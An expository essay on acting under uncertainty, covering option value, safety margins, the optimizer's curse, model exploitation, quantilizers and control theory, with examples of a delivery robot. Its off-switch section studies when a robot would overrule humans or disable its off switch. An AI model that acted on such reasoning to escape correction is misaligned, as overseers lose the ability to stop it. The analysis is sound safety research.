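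Economists use "option value" for two different quantities. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates the value of learning, for an agent that has already decided to wait, from the net value of waiting. In the factory example, the value of learning is $113.64 and the delay costs $27.27, so the net value of waiting is $86.36. An overprecise agent misjudges the value of learning, even though it calculates the cost of the delay correctly.

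According to the OECD, waiting has option value only if there is a chance to learn, as well as uncertainty and irreversibility. A delivery robot that waits at the kerb for ten minutes learns nothing about the ice further on, so a wider forecast gives it no reason to wait. The simple version of the theory also assumes an all-or-nothing choice. In *Information and the concept of option value*, Hanemann (1989) found that some of its conclusions need changing when a landowner can develop part of the land.

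### How far value should exceed cost

Most agents can wait more than one period, and new information keeps arriving. McDonald and Siegel analysed this case in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the theory further in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. McDonald and Siegel's opening example is a canal through Everglades National Park. The government can postpone the canal for as long as it likes, but it can't repair the damage to the wetlands after building it.

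Let *I* be the cost of a project and *V* its value today, which the agent can observe. *V* drifts and fluctuates at random, and its percentage changes have a standard deviation of *σ* a year. The interest rate is *r*. The payout rate, *δ*, is the project's yearly income as a share of its value, which the agent gives up for as long as it waits. Let *F*(*V*) be the value of the right to invest. That right pays nothing while the agent holds it, so its value has to grow at the interest rate on average. For a risk-neutral agent this requires

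½*σ*²*V*²*F*″ + (*r* − *δ*)*VF*′ − *rF* = 0

The solution is a constant times *V*^*b*, where

*b* = ½ − (*r* − *δ*)/*σ*² + √{[(*r* − *δ*)/*σ*² − ½]² + 2*r*/*σ*²}

The agent should invest when *V* reaches some threshold *V*\*. At that point the right to invest must be worth exactly what investing yields, *V*\* − *I*. The two curves must also have the same slope there, so *F*′ = 1, because otherwise a slightly different threshold would be better. For a power function *VF*′ = *bF*, so *V*\* = *b*(*V*\* − *I*), and therefore

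*V*\*/*I* = *b*/(*b* − 1)

Suppose *r* and *δ* are both 4% and *σ* is 20%. Then *b* is 2, and the agent should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. McDonald and Siegel give this threshold as a rule of thumb for projects whose value has no expected drift and whose growth has a variance equal to the interest rate.

An agent that believes *σ* is 10% computes a *b* of 3.37 and invests when the value reaches 1.42 times the cost. If value and cost are equal today, the right to invest is worth 25% of the cost to an agent with the correct threshold, but only about 21% to the overprecise agent, which loses about 17% of the option's value by investing too early. The overprecise agent also estimates that the right is worth only 13% of the cost, so it would sell it too cheaply.

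The same calculation gives the loss for other beliefs, when the true standard deviation is 20% and the project starts below both thresholds:

| Believed standard deviation | Invests when value/cost reaches | Share of option value lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 100% |
| 5% | 1.19 | 46% |
| 10% | 1.42 | 17% |
| 20% | 2.00 | 0% |
| 30% | 2.76 | 8% |
| 40% | 3.73 | 22% |

An agent that believes the standard deviation is zero follows the usual textbook rule of investing as soon as value covers cost, and at that moment it gains nothing. But overestimating and underestimating do much more similar amounts of harm here than in betting. An agent whose estimate is double the true standard deviation loses slightly more than one whose estimate is half, because it waits too long and forgoes income. A designer who widens an agent's forecasts to be safe can't assume that the extra caution does little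 harm.

Abandoning a project can also be irreversible. McDonald and Siegel apply their analysis to scrapping a project. With the same 4% rates and a fixed scrap value, an owner should keep the project until its value falls to half the scrap value. An owner who believes *σ* is 10% scraps it at 70% of the scrap value. In this model, underestimating variance leads an agent to act too early, whether starting a project or scrapping one.

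None of this depends on risk aversion. Pindyck stresses that greater uncertainty makes a right to invest more valuable but reduces actual investment, even for a risk-neutral firm. He uses this to explain why oil companies in the mid-1980s, when oil prices fell and seemed harder to predict, paid more than ever for land that might hold oil but spent less on developing it.

### When delay is the dangerous choice

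An agent has less reason to wait if the project pays a high income or if the opportunity might disappear. Raising the payout rate from 4% to 8% lowers the correct threshold from 2.0 to 1.39 times the cost. McDonald and Siegel also model the risk that the project's value suddenly drops to zero, as it might if a competitor brought out a better product. This has the same effect as adding the yearly chance of the drop to the interest rate. If the value has no drift otherwise, a 10% chance lowers the threshold from 2.0 to 1.46. They find that even an agent that expects the value to shrink by 5% a year should wait until the project is worth about 1.2 times its cost, if the interest rate and the variance are both 2%.

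Doing nothing can be irreversible too. Suppose the managers of a fishery can cut this year's catch at a cost of $30 million or wait for next year's survey. If the stock is below 70 units, it will collapse for good, and the collapse would cost $1 billion. Their best estimate is 100 units. If they believe the standard deviation is 10, they put the chance of collapse at 0.13% and the expected loss at $1.3 million, so they wait. If the true standard deviation is 20, the chance is 6.7% and the expected loss is $67 million, so they should have cut the catch if that would have prevented the collapse.

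Here the overprecise agent is reckless because it waits. A rule that uncertain agents should do nothing would make this mistake worse. It is more useful to ask which available action leaves the most choices open, and sometimes that is acting at once.

### Safety margins

Engineers often express a safety requirement as a maximum probability of failure and then convert it into a distance, a load or a temperature. Suppose a delivery robot needs 4 metres on average to stop at a kerb and estimates the standard deviation at half a metre. If stopping distances follow a bell curve, 0.1% of them are more than 3.09 standard deviations above the mean. The robot therefore starts braking about 5.5 metres before the kerb and expects to overrun once in 1,000 stops.

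If the true standard deviation is 1 metre, the same margin is 1.545 standard deviations wide, and the robot overruns on 6.1% of stops. At 20 stops a day, the robot's estimate implies one overrun every 50 days, but the true rate is more than one a day.

The damage is greater for stricter requirements, because the tail of a bell curve falls off so steeply. With a true standard deviation twice the believed one, failure rates change as follows:

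| Intended failure rate | Margin in believed standard deviations | Actual failure rate | Multiple of intended rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 21% | 4 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 6.1% | 61 |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 0.9% | about 8,700 |

If the true standard deviation is only 25% larger than the agent believes, a safety margin meant to fail 0.1% of the time will fail 0.67% of the time.

Long plans add to the problem. Over 100 independent steps, the chance of at least one failure is 9.5% if each step has a 0.1% chance of failing, and 99.8% if each has a 6.1% chance. Backup systems also lose most of their value. An agent that relies on two independent safeguards, each with an intended failure rate of 0.1%, expects both to fail once in a million uses. If each actually fails 6.1% of the time, both fail about once in 270 uses.

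A margin based on a small sample can miss its target failure rate even if the variance estimate is right on average. Suppose the robot has measured only five stops. Sometimes they happen to be unusually alike, which makes the margin far too small. Averaged over the possible samples, the next stop follows a Student *t* distribution, which looks like a bell curve with heavier tails. A margin of 3.09 estimated standard deviations then fails about 2.4% of the time.

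To reduce the failure rate to 0.1% with five observations, the robot would need a margin of about 7.9 estimated standard deviations. With 30 observations, the original margin fails about 0.25% of the time if stopping distances follow a bell curve.

### When the variance itself is unknown

The heavier tail has a more disturbing consequence if losses are unlimited. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asked how much present consumption a society should give up to gain one guaranteed unit of consumption in the distant future. Let *Y* be the log growth of consumption and *γ* the society's risk aversion. The answer is proportional to E[e^(−*γY*)], because an extra unit is worth more in a future where people are poor. If *Y* follows a normal distribution with mean *m* and a known standard deviation *s*, this average is e^(−*γm* + *γ*²*s*²/2),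 which is finite.

If the society has to estimate *s* from past data, *Y* follows a Student *t* distribution instead. The probability of a very bad outcome then shrinks like a power of its size, while the value of an extra unit grows exponentially. The exponential growth eventually outpaces the fall in probability, so the average value of an extra unit is infinite for any finite number of observations. Weitzman calls a general version of this result the dismal theorem. It holds for distributions other than the bell curve too, provided the scale is unknown, the prior belief doesn't rule out very large scales and losses have no limit.

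Weitzman removes the infinity by putting a floor under consumption, but the answer then depends on where the floor is. He derives the floor from the amount that people would pay to reduce the risk of total catastrophe. With *γ* = 2, the floor is about 1% of present consumption if people would pay 100 times consumption per unit of probability, and about 0.1% if they would pay 1,000 times.

Suppose *Y* follows a *t* distribution with a mean of zero, four degrees of freedom and a scale of 0.1, and *γ* is 2. Without uncertainty, a guaranteed future unit of consumption would be worth one present unit. Outcomes at or below the floor add 0.007 to that value if the floor is 1% of present consumption, 0.13 if it is 0.1%, and about 4 if it is 0.01%. If *Y* instead follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, these outcomes add almost nothing in all three cases. A society that treats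 its estimate of *s* as exact would therefore not notice that its decision depends on the floor.

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), the economist William Nordhaus accepted that the choice of distribution matters but argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) developed the objection with a simpler model, in which fat tails alone are not enough to make the average infinite. The average stays finite if the chance of consumption falling below a fraction *c* of its present level shrinks faster than *c*^*γ*, where *γ* is risk aversion. To estimate how fast it shrinks in practice, Nordhaus examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. For falls of more than 15%, the estimated exponent was 4.2, well above the risk aversion of 2 that Weitzman considers plausible.

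This evidence is weakest for the largest falls, which matter most to the argument. For falls of more than 70%, Nordhaus estimated the exponent at 2.4 with a standard error of 0.75, so the true value could be 2 or less. The most extreme observations all came from Liberia. Past national disasters may also be a poor guide to a disaster that affects every country.

Nordhaus also objected that the usual utility function implies absurd choices. A society that used it would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that would reduce consumption to zero, however tiny the chance of a collision. Weitzman had answered an earlier form of this criticism in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), pointing out that Nordhaus used the same kind of function in his own climate models. He argued that if replacing the function changes the conclusions, that supports his point that they depend on assumptions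 about extremes that nobody can check.

Nordhaus's most useful objection for planning is that the theorem doesn't compare the available plans. If every plan has an infinite expected loss, the calculation can't rank them, and if no plan can prevent the worst outcomes, those outcomes make no difference to the choice. When an agent has a limited amount to lose, such as a robot that can at worst destroy itself and a parcel, the expected loss is finite. Weitzman agrees that fat tails matter less when possible losses have a natural limit. The theorem therefore gives a reason to limit what an agent with uncertain variance can destroy, since a few more observations won't establish how likely extreme losses are, but it doesn't show that the agent should always refuse to act.

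### The value of asking first

An agent can sometimes get the missing information from a person. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot considering an action whose exact value to a human, *u*, it doesn't know. Its goal is to do whatever is best for the human. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

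Suppose the human knows *u* and allows the action only if *u* is positive. Waiting then yields *u* when the action is good and zero when it is bad. Without asking, the robot can only choose between the average value of acting and zero. The advantage of asking is therefore

E[max(*u*, 0)] − max(E[*u*], 0)

This is Fisher's option value again, except that the new information comes from the human's decision instead of next year's news. Option value can't be negative, so a robot that trusts the human's judgement never gains by disabling its off switch. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, an agent that maximises an average can ignore uncertainty about what to value only if it can't learn more, and the off switch lets it learn more.

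If the robot's belief about *u* is a bell curve with a positive mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the advantage of asking is *σφ*(*μ*/*σ*) − *μΦ*(−*μ*/*σ*), where *φ*(*x*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *x* and *Φ*(*x*) is the area under it to the left of *x*. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, asking is worth 0.083. At a standard deviation of 0.5 it is worth 0.004, about a twentieth as much, and at 0.25 about two millionths. If the true standard deviation is 1 and the time and attention needed to ask reduce the payoff by 0.01, a robot with the correct belief will ask, but one that believes the standard deviation is 0.5 will go ahead, although the action is harmful 16% of the time.

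The sign of the mean determines what the overprecise robot does instead of asking. If its mean is −1, asking has the same advantage, but a robot that doesn't ask will switch itself off. Underestimated variance then makes it too timid, because it abandons a proposal that the human would have approved 16% of the time.

People also make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They model human error by assuming that a person allows an action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*u*/*β*)), where *u* is the action's value to that person. When *β* is close to zero, the person is almost always right, and when it is very large, the person's choice is close to a coin flip. For a given *β*, mistakes are most likely when *u* is close to zero, which means little is at stake.

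In this model there is an exact condition for when the robot should ask. Compare an action that helps by some amount *x* with one that harms by *x*. Under the robot's bell curve, the odds that the action helps are e^(2*μx*/*σ*²) to 1. The odds that the person judges it correctly are e^(*x*/*β*) to 1. If the person's odds are better, asking improves the result, and the comparison comes out the same for every *x*. So a robot that expects the action to help should ask whenever

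*β* < *σ*²/(2*μ*)

The amount of human error to tolerate is proportional to the robot's variance. With a mean and standard deviation of 1, the robot should defer to anyone with a *β* below 0.5, which includes people who would allow an action with a value of −1 almost 12% of the time. If it believes the standard deviation is 0.5, the limit falls to 0.125, and it will defer only to people who would make that mistake less than about once in 3,000 times. A robot with no uncertainty will defer only to a person who never errs.

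Given its beliefs, an overprecise robot can have a sensible reason to overrule people. It compares their error rate with its own, which it greatly underestimates. Telling it more about human fallibility would make it less willing to ask, even if everything it learned was true.

Too much uncertainty also makes a robot less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that receives a noisy signal of what its user wants, and varied how uncertain it was after seeing the signal. The human got the most value when the robot's variance was exactly what the evidence warranted. With more variance, the robot was more willing to wait but proposed worse actions, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same trade-off as a fine balance between a robot that resists correction and one too inefficient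 to be useful.

The game also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if there were other sources, the robot might do better by disabling the switch, learning what it needs from them and then deciding for itself. An agent that estimates its uncertainty correctly has a reason to gather information before it acts, but it will ask a person only if that is the best way to get it.

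## Decision theory: why searching many plans makes the error worse

A planner may score thousands of plans before it chooses one. Every score contains some error, and the plan with the highest score is usually overrated. An agent that underestimates these errors accepts the highest score without correcting it, so its forecast for the chosen plan becomes less accurate as it searches more plans.

### The optimizer's curse

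Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Suppose an agent scores several equally good plans. Each score is the plan's true average value plus a random error that averages zero, so no score is biased. But the agent picks the plan with the highest score, and the highest of several random errors is usually positive. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the winning score exceeds the truth by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three plans, 1.54 with 10, 2.51 with 100 and 3.24 with 1,000. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites a classical result that this average can't exceed √(2 ln *N*) standard deviations for *N* plans, so it grows slowly, though it keeps growing without limit as plans are added.

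The excess is smaller when some plans are clearly better than others. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give simulated results for three plans whose scores have an error of 1. If the true values are 1 apart, the agent picks the best plan 73% of the time and overestimates its choice by 0.54 on average. If they are 3 apart, it picks the best plan 98% of the time and overestimates its choice by only 0.07. The excess is also smaller when plans share errors. If every pair of errors has correlation *ρ*, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

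Selecting the highest-scoring plan also makes its confidence interval less reliable. Suppose each score comes with a 90% interval that is correct for that plan on its own. If the agent picks the highest-scoring of 10 equally good plans, the winner's interval contains the true value only about 60% of the time. With 100 plans, it does so less than 1% of the time. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2021), in *Inference on Winners*, derive intervals and estimates that stay valid for a winner chosen this way.

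A plan with many decision points gives the error more chances to build up. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, describes a tree in which chance determines which of several two-way choices the agent will face. The agent overestimates the value of its preferred option at every choice, so averaging over the tree doesn't remove the bias. If the agent faces the choices one after another, the overestimates add up. Suppose the delivery robot's route has ten junctions, each with two equally fast options, and its estimate for each option has an independent error of one minute. Although its choices save no time, the robot will expect to save 0.56 minutes at each junction, or 5.6 minutes in all.

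Gelman points out that the curse makes the forecast for the chosen option too optimistic, but that picking the highest score can still be the right decision. However, an agent also uses the forecast to decide whether to act at all. Suppose the robot has an exact estimate of 30 minutes for the dry route and considers 100 untested shortcuts that each take 32 minutes on average. If its estimates for the shortcuts have a standard error of 2 minutes, the best-looking one appears to take about 27 minutes. The robot takes it and loses 2 minutes on average, which is a mistake even if the robot is indifferent to risk.

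### Shrinking the scores

*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a forum post, quotes Smith and Winkler's remedy, which is to treat each score as evidence about a plan's value and combine it with a prior belief. Suppose the true values of the available plans follow a bell curve with mean *m* and variance *s*². A plan's score *x* is its true value plus an independent error with variance *τ*². The scores then have variance *s*² + *τ*², and their covariance with the true values is *s*². The best prediction of the value is a straight line in *x* whose slope is the covariance divided by the variance of the scores:

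best estimate = *m* + [*s*²/(*s*² + *τ*²)] × (*x* − *m*)

The fraction in brackets is the same one that sets the right share of the Kelly bet for a raw estimate of an investment's return. It pulls every score towards the prior mean, and more strongly when the error variance is larger. If the variances are right, the curse disappears and choosing the highest estimate adds no bias, because each estimate already uses all the information in the plan's score.

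An agent that treats its scores as exact sets *τ*² to zero and doesn't shrink them. The error in those scores is epistemic, so a world model can predict pedestrians and traffic lights perfectly and still understate it.

Shrinkage can change the ranking of plans when their error variances differ. If all plans have the same prior and the same error variance, it changes only the forecasts. Take a prior with mean 0 and variance 1. A familiar plan scores 2 with an error standard deviation of 1, so shrinkage multiplies its score by 1/2 and the plan is worth 1.0. A novel plan scores 3 with an error standard deviation of 3, so shrinkage multiplies its score by 1/10 and the plan is worth 0.3. An agent that assumes an error standard deviation of 1 for both plans values them at 1.0 and 1.5. It picks the novel plan, expects 1.5 and gets 0.3 on average.

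A commenter on the forum post illustrated this problem with ten boxes of gold coins. One box held 50 coins and was labeled accurately. The other nine held 45 coins each, but the commenter labeled each one with 45 plus the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. The highest of those nine labels was 60, so anyone who picked the box with the highest label would have gotten 45 coins instead of 50.

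A larger search makes such mistakes more common. Suppose 90% of the plans are familiar and 10% are novel, with the same prior and errors as before, and the agent again assumes an error of 1 for all of them. By calculation, the average results are as follows:

| Plans searched | Value the agent expects | Value it gets | Value with correct error variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
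| 100 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.1 | 1.0 | 2.7 |

Searching a thousand times as many plans roughly quadruples the value the agent forecasts but hardly changes the value it gets. A novel plan scores highest about a quarter of the time when the agent searches 10 plans, three quarters of the time when it searches 100, and more than 99% of the time when it searches 1,000. Searching more plans therefore makes the agent more likely to choose one whose error it understates most, even when such plans are a small minority. An agent with the correct variances benefits every time it searches more plans.

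The correction is only as accurate as its estimates of the two variances. The agent can estimate their sum, *s*² + *τ*², from the spread of the scores, but not how much of it is error. The prior can also differ between kinds of plan. If the true values of novel plans had a variance of 9 instead of 1, the novel plan in the example would be worth 1.5 and the agent would be right to choose it. An agent that overestimates its errors will reject good novel plans. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from each score has a similar effect to shrinkage and needs the same estimate of the error.

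Another commenter suggests putting the most effort into checking the plans that look best. An independent test of the winning plan is free of the curse, because the agent didn't choose the plan for its result on that test. Rerunning the same world model isn't an independent test, because it averages out simulation noise but repeats the model's errors.

### Model exploitation

The optimizer's curse treats errors as random, but a world model's errors are fixed once training ends, and a planner can search for them. Researchers call the result model exploitation. An agent that learned to play the video game *Doom* inside its own model, for example, found a policy that worked only there. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition. Let *J*(*π*) be the expected sum of discounted rewards from policy *π* in the real environment, and *Ĵ*(*π*) the same quantity in the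 world model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies *π* and *π*′ such that

*J*(*π*) > *J*(*π*′) but *Ĵ*(*π*′) > *Ĵ*(*π*)

In other words, the model ranks at least one pair of policies in the wrong order. The paper proves that this is almost unavoidable when the agent can choose from a large set of policies. The set is large enough if it contains some policy and every small change to that policy's action probabilities. The only exceptions are when the model ranks all the policies correctly, or when every policy is equally good in the model or in reality.

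The proof relies on small changes to a policy. If some change raises the policy's real value but lowers its value in the model, then a small step in that direction and a small step in the opposite direction give two policies that the model ranks in the wrong order. To avoid this, the real and modeled values would have to rise fastest in the same direction at every policy in the set, and the paper shows that they would then rank all policies identically. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies doesn't help, because that set is also large enough for the proof to apply. With a finite list of policies, a wrong model may rank them all correctly, but nobody has found a simple general condition that guarantees it.

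By itself this is a weak result, since a reversed pair may differ by a trivial amount and the planner may never choose the worse policy. The paper therefore also defines *ε*-exploitability, in which both inequalities must hold by more than *ε*. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and the discount factor is *γ*, so the effective planning horizon is 1/(1 − *γ*) steps. Let *δ* be the largest gap, over all states and actions, between the probabilities that the model and reality give to any event at the next step. No reversal larger than *ε* is possible if the effective horizon is at most

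*H* = ½{1 + *ε* + √[(1 − *ε*)² + 4*ε*/*δ*]}

In the worst case, an agent earns 1 per step until it falls into a trap, and then earns nothing. One action is safe and the other has probability *δ* of leading into the trap at each step, but the agent's model swaps the two. With an effective horizon of *h*, the safe policy is worth *h* and the risky one is worth *h*/[1 + (*h* − 1)*δ*]. Setting the difference equal to *ε* and solving for *h* gives the formula.

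If *δ* is 0.01 and *ε* is 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps. To plan 101 steps ahead with the same tolerance, the agent needs a *δ* of 0.0001, so a horizon about ten times as long requires a model a hundred times as accurate. The bound is conservative for most models. In two examples with a horizon of 10, the largest actual reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, while the bounds were 8.79 and 8.52.

These results depend only on average returns and the gap *δ*, not on variance or calibration, so they apply equally to models whose predictions are too narrow, too wide or centred in the wrong place. A model can have perfect coverage and still rank two policies wrongly. Overprecision does harm when the agent has to judge its own *δ*. If it believes *δ* is 0.0001 when it is actually 0.01, it will plan 101 steps ahead, and a reversal could then lower its return by up to 50.5 out of a possible 101.

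### Planning less far ahead

Even an agent that cares about the distant future can get a better policy by planning over a shorter horizon when it estimates its model from data, as *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* showed (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015). *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) repeated one of the experiments in random environments with ten states, two actions and a true discount factor of 0.99. Agents that learned their models from between 5 and 50 short trajectories did best with an intermediate discount factor, and the best discount factor rose with the amount of data.

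One reason is that a shorter horizon reduces the number of policies that can be optimal. An agent that looks only at the next reward has one best policy, whatever its model predicts about later states. As the horizon grows, more policies become optimal under some possible model, up to a limit of 1,024 in an environment of this size, so an error in the model has more ways to make the wrong policy look best.

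Lowering the discount factor is also a way of inflating variance. Suppose an agent keeps its true discount factor *γ* but assumes that at each step it has a probability *w* of landing in a completely random state. The expected value of a random state is the same whatever the agent does, so it can't affect the choice. The agent therefore chooses as it would in the original problem with a discount factor of (1 − *w*)*γ*. For example, lowering the factor from 0.99 to 0.891 gives the same policy as adding a 10% chance of a random jump to every prediction.

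As *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains, this equivalence also reveals a weakness, because the same 10% applies however much data the agent has. It is like adding one imaginary random observation for every nine real ones, so an action with 900 observations gets 100 imaginary ones and an action with nine gets one. An agent should instead distrust its model most where it has the least data. Consistent with this, *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that a lower discount factor helped more when the data covered the states evenly. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) sets a separate horizon for each state, based on a learned estimate of the model's accumulated error nearby. This worked better than a model-free method and other model-based ones, but it depends on the agent being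 able to estimate its own errors.

Short horizons can also make an agent reckless. Suppose an action earns 1 now and causes a loss of 10 twenty steps later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the loss counts as 8.2, so the agent refuses. With 0.85, it counts as 0.39, so the agent accepts. A short horizon protects against errors in long forecasts by ignoring the long run, but this means also ignoring permanent damage that the model predicts correctly. If the model is accurate, the short horizon has no benefit to offset the resulting loss in performance. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari, 2016) relates the size of that loss to features of the rewards and the dynamics.

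### Simpler plans

Arumugam and colleagues call the general problem planner overfitting, by analogy with a statistical model that fits the noise in its data. They prove that if an agent plans within a restricted set of policies, its loss compared with the best possible policy is at most

(loss from the restriction) + 2 × (largest error in the model's value for any policy in the set)

Enlarging the set reduces the first term and increases the second, so the best size is usually somewhere in between.

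An agent can restrict the set of plans by planning as if some fraction of its own actions will be random. A plan that works only if every step goes exactly right in the model then scores poorly. In the random environments, this gave almost the same results as a shorter horizon. An intermediate fraction worked best, and less randomness was needed as data increased.

Arumugam and colleagues also limited the size of the neural network that represented the policy. They trained a world model on 40,000 episodes of Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, and then trained policies inside it with between 1 and 2,000 hidden units. Larger policies performed better in the model, but in the actual environment performance fell once the network had more than about 250 units.

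A simple policy can still exploit an error that is easy to reach, such as a single action whose danger is missing from the model. A policy that is too simple may be unable to express any good plan. How simple the policy should be depends on how wrong the model is, so an agent that underestimates its model's errors will choose a policy that is too complex.

### Quantilization

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as an alternative to an agent that always takes the top-scoring plan. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution over plans, such as how often people choose each one. It ranks the plans by score and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, in proportion to the base distribution. With *q* = 1 it samples from the whole base distribution, and as *q* approaches zero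 it becomes an ordinary maximizer.

A quantilizer can't choose any plan more than 1/*q* times as often as the base distribution does. Suppose human couriers' routes have hidden costs, missing from the robot's model, that average 5 cents a trip. If hidden costs are never negative, a robot that picks from the couriers' top 10% of routes will incur at most 50 cents a trip in hidden costs on average, however badly its model scores the routes. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that no other strategy has a better guarantee if the designer knows only a limit on the average hidden cost under the base distribution.

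Quantilization also caps the optimizer's curse. Among equally good plans, the scores in the top 10% exceed the truth by about 1.75 error standard deviations on average, whether the agent searches a thousand plans or a billion. In the mixed pool of familiar and novel plans, an agent that assumes the same error variance for every plan gets about 1.1 by picking at random from the top 10%, compared with 0.8 by taking the top score among 1,000 plans. Quantilization is still a poor substitute for knowing the variances, since an agent with the correct ones gets 2.3 by maximizing.

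A comment on another forum post, *Explained simply quantilizers*, suggests a simpler version that draws *N* plans from the base distribution and takes the best. This method chooses any given plan at most *N* times as often as the base distribution does, so the protection weakens as *N* grows.

The guarantee depends on the base distribution, so if the couriers are reckless, the robot may be up to ten times worse. The guarantee also requires a limit on how much the score can underestimate a plan. Carey shows that if hidden benefits could be unlimited but hidden costs could not, either maximizing or copying the base distribution gives a better guarantee than quantilizing. If neither has a limit, only copying has any guarantee.

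Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with a misleading reward. This is a different fault from a misleading world model, but both push the search toward plans whose value is overestimated. In all three tasks, maximizers scored high on the misleading reward but did badly at the real task, where quantilizers did better. Compared with plain imitation of human players, picking from the top 1% of demonstrations was substantially better at making a one-legged robot hop. Quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation at driving a car and playing pinball, even though pinball was the only task in which the theory gave them a guarantee.

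Repeated decisions weaken the protection further. A robot that quantilizes separately on each of sixteen blocks, with *q* = 10%, could follow a particular disastrous route up to 10¹⁶ times as often as the couriers do. If it chooses once among complete routes, the factor is at most 10. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to decisions over many steps and gives an efficient algorithm, but assumes that the harms from different steps are independent. An error that persists across steps, such as misjudging the grip on ice, could violate that assumption.

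## Control theory: when ignoring uncertainty makes a controller too aggressive

Control theory studies controllers, which are agents such as thermostats, autopilots and central banks that repeatedly act, measure the result and adjust. In one important class of problems, a controller can ignore the variance of its forecasts without choosing worse actions. Outside that class, a controller that ignores uncertainty about the effects of its actions usually acts too aggressively, though some kinds of uncertainty justify stronger action.

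### When the average is enough

Suppose a greenhouse is *x* degrees away from its target temperature. The controller changes the temperature by *u*, and the weather adds a random disturbance with mean zero and variance *σ*². If the loss is the square of the remaining deviation, its expected value is

(*x* + *u*)² + *σ*²

The controller can't affect *σ*², so its best action is *u* = −*x*, however large the disturbance is. This holds because the action has a linear effect, the loss is quadratic and the noise is additive.

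The economist Herbert Simon showed in 1956 that the same holds over many periods, and Theil (1957), in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, extended the result. The expected future loss is still a quadratic function of the state plus a constant, and the noise affects only the constant. As Hansen and Sargent (2004) explain in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”*, a controller can therefore solve its problem as if it knew the future, then replace each unknown future value with its best forecast. This property is called certainty equivalence.

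QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence*, an online lecture, checks the result on a system that keeps 90% of its deviation from one step to the next. The loss weights squared deviations and squared actions equally, with a discount factor of 0.95. As the standard deviation of the noise rises from 0 to 3, the best action remains about 0.52 times the deviation, in the opposite direction. But by the lecture's formula, the discounted loss due to noise rises from about 28 at a standard deviation of 1 to about 252 at 3. A controller that believes the standard deviation is 1 when it is 3 therefore still chooses the best action but expects only a ninth of the loss from noise, an error that matters only if the controller can decline the job.

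Acting on the average can go badly wrong under other conditions. In an example from the lecture notes *Certainty equivalence*, an agent must choose −1 or +1, and its loss is the distance from its choice to an unknown number. Suppose the number is −1 with probability 99% and 99 with probability 1%. The average is zero, so an agent that plans on the average has no reason to prefer either choice. But its expected loss is 2.96 if it picks +1 and only 1 if it picks −1.

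### When the effect of the action is uncertain

In 1967 the economist William Brainard considered a policymaker who doesn't know how strongly a policy will work. Suppose the greenhouse needs to warm by *y* degrees, and each unit of heating warms it by an uncertain amount with mean *a* and standard deviation *s*. With *u* units of heating, the expected squared miss is

(*y* − *au*)² + *s*²*u*²

The variance now depends on the action, because doubling the heating doubles any error in its effect. Setting the slope to zero gives −2*a*(*y* − *au*) + 2*s*²*u* = 0, so the best action is

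*u* = *ay*/(*a*² + *s*²)

A controller that ignores *s* applies *y*/*a*, which is larger than the best action by a factor of 1 + *s*²/*a*². Its expected loss exceeds the minimum by the same factor. If *a* and *s* are both 1 and the greenhouse is 10 degrees too cold, the best action is 5 units, with an expected loss of 50. Ignoring *s* doubles the action to 10 units and the expected loss to 100, the same loss as leaving the heating off. If *s* were larger than *a*, ignoring it would be worse than leaving the heating off.

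*Policymaking under uncertainty* (Barlevy, 2009) explains that caution is best when stronger actions make the outcome more volatile. Additive noise gives no such reason for caution, because it is the same whatever the controller does.

Whether it is worse to underestimate or overestimate *s* depends on its true size. With *a* = 1 and a true *s* of 2, halving the estimate raises the expected loss by 56%, and doubling it raises the loss by about 12%. With a true *s* of 0.5, these figures are reversed. At *s* = 1, both mistakes raise the loss by the same amount. So underestimating is worse when the controller knows little about the effect of its actions, but a controller that understands its actions fairly well loses more by being too cautious.

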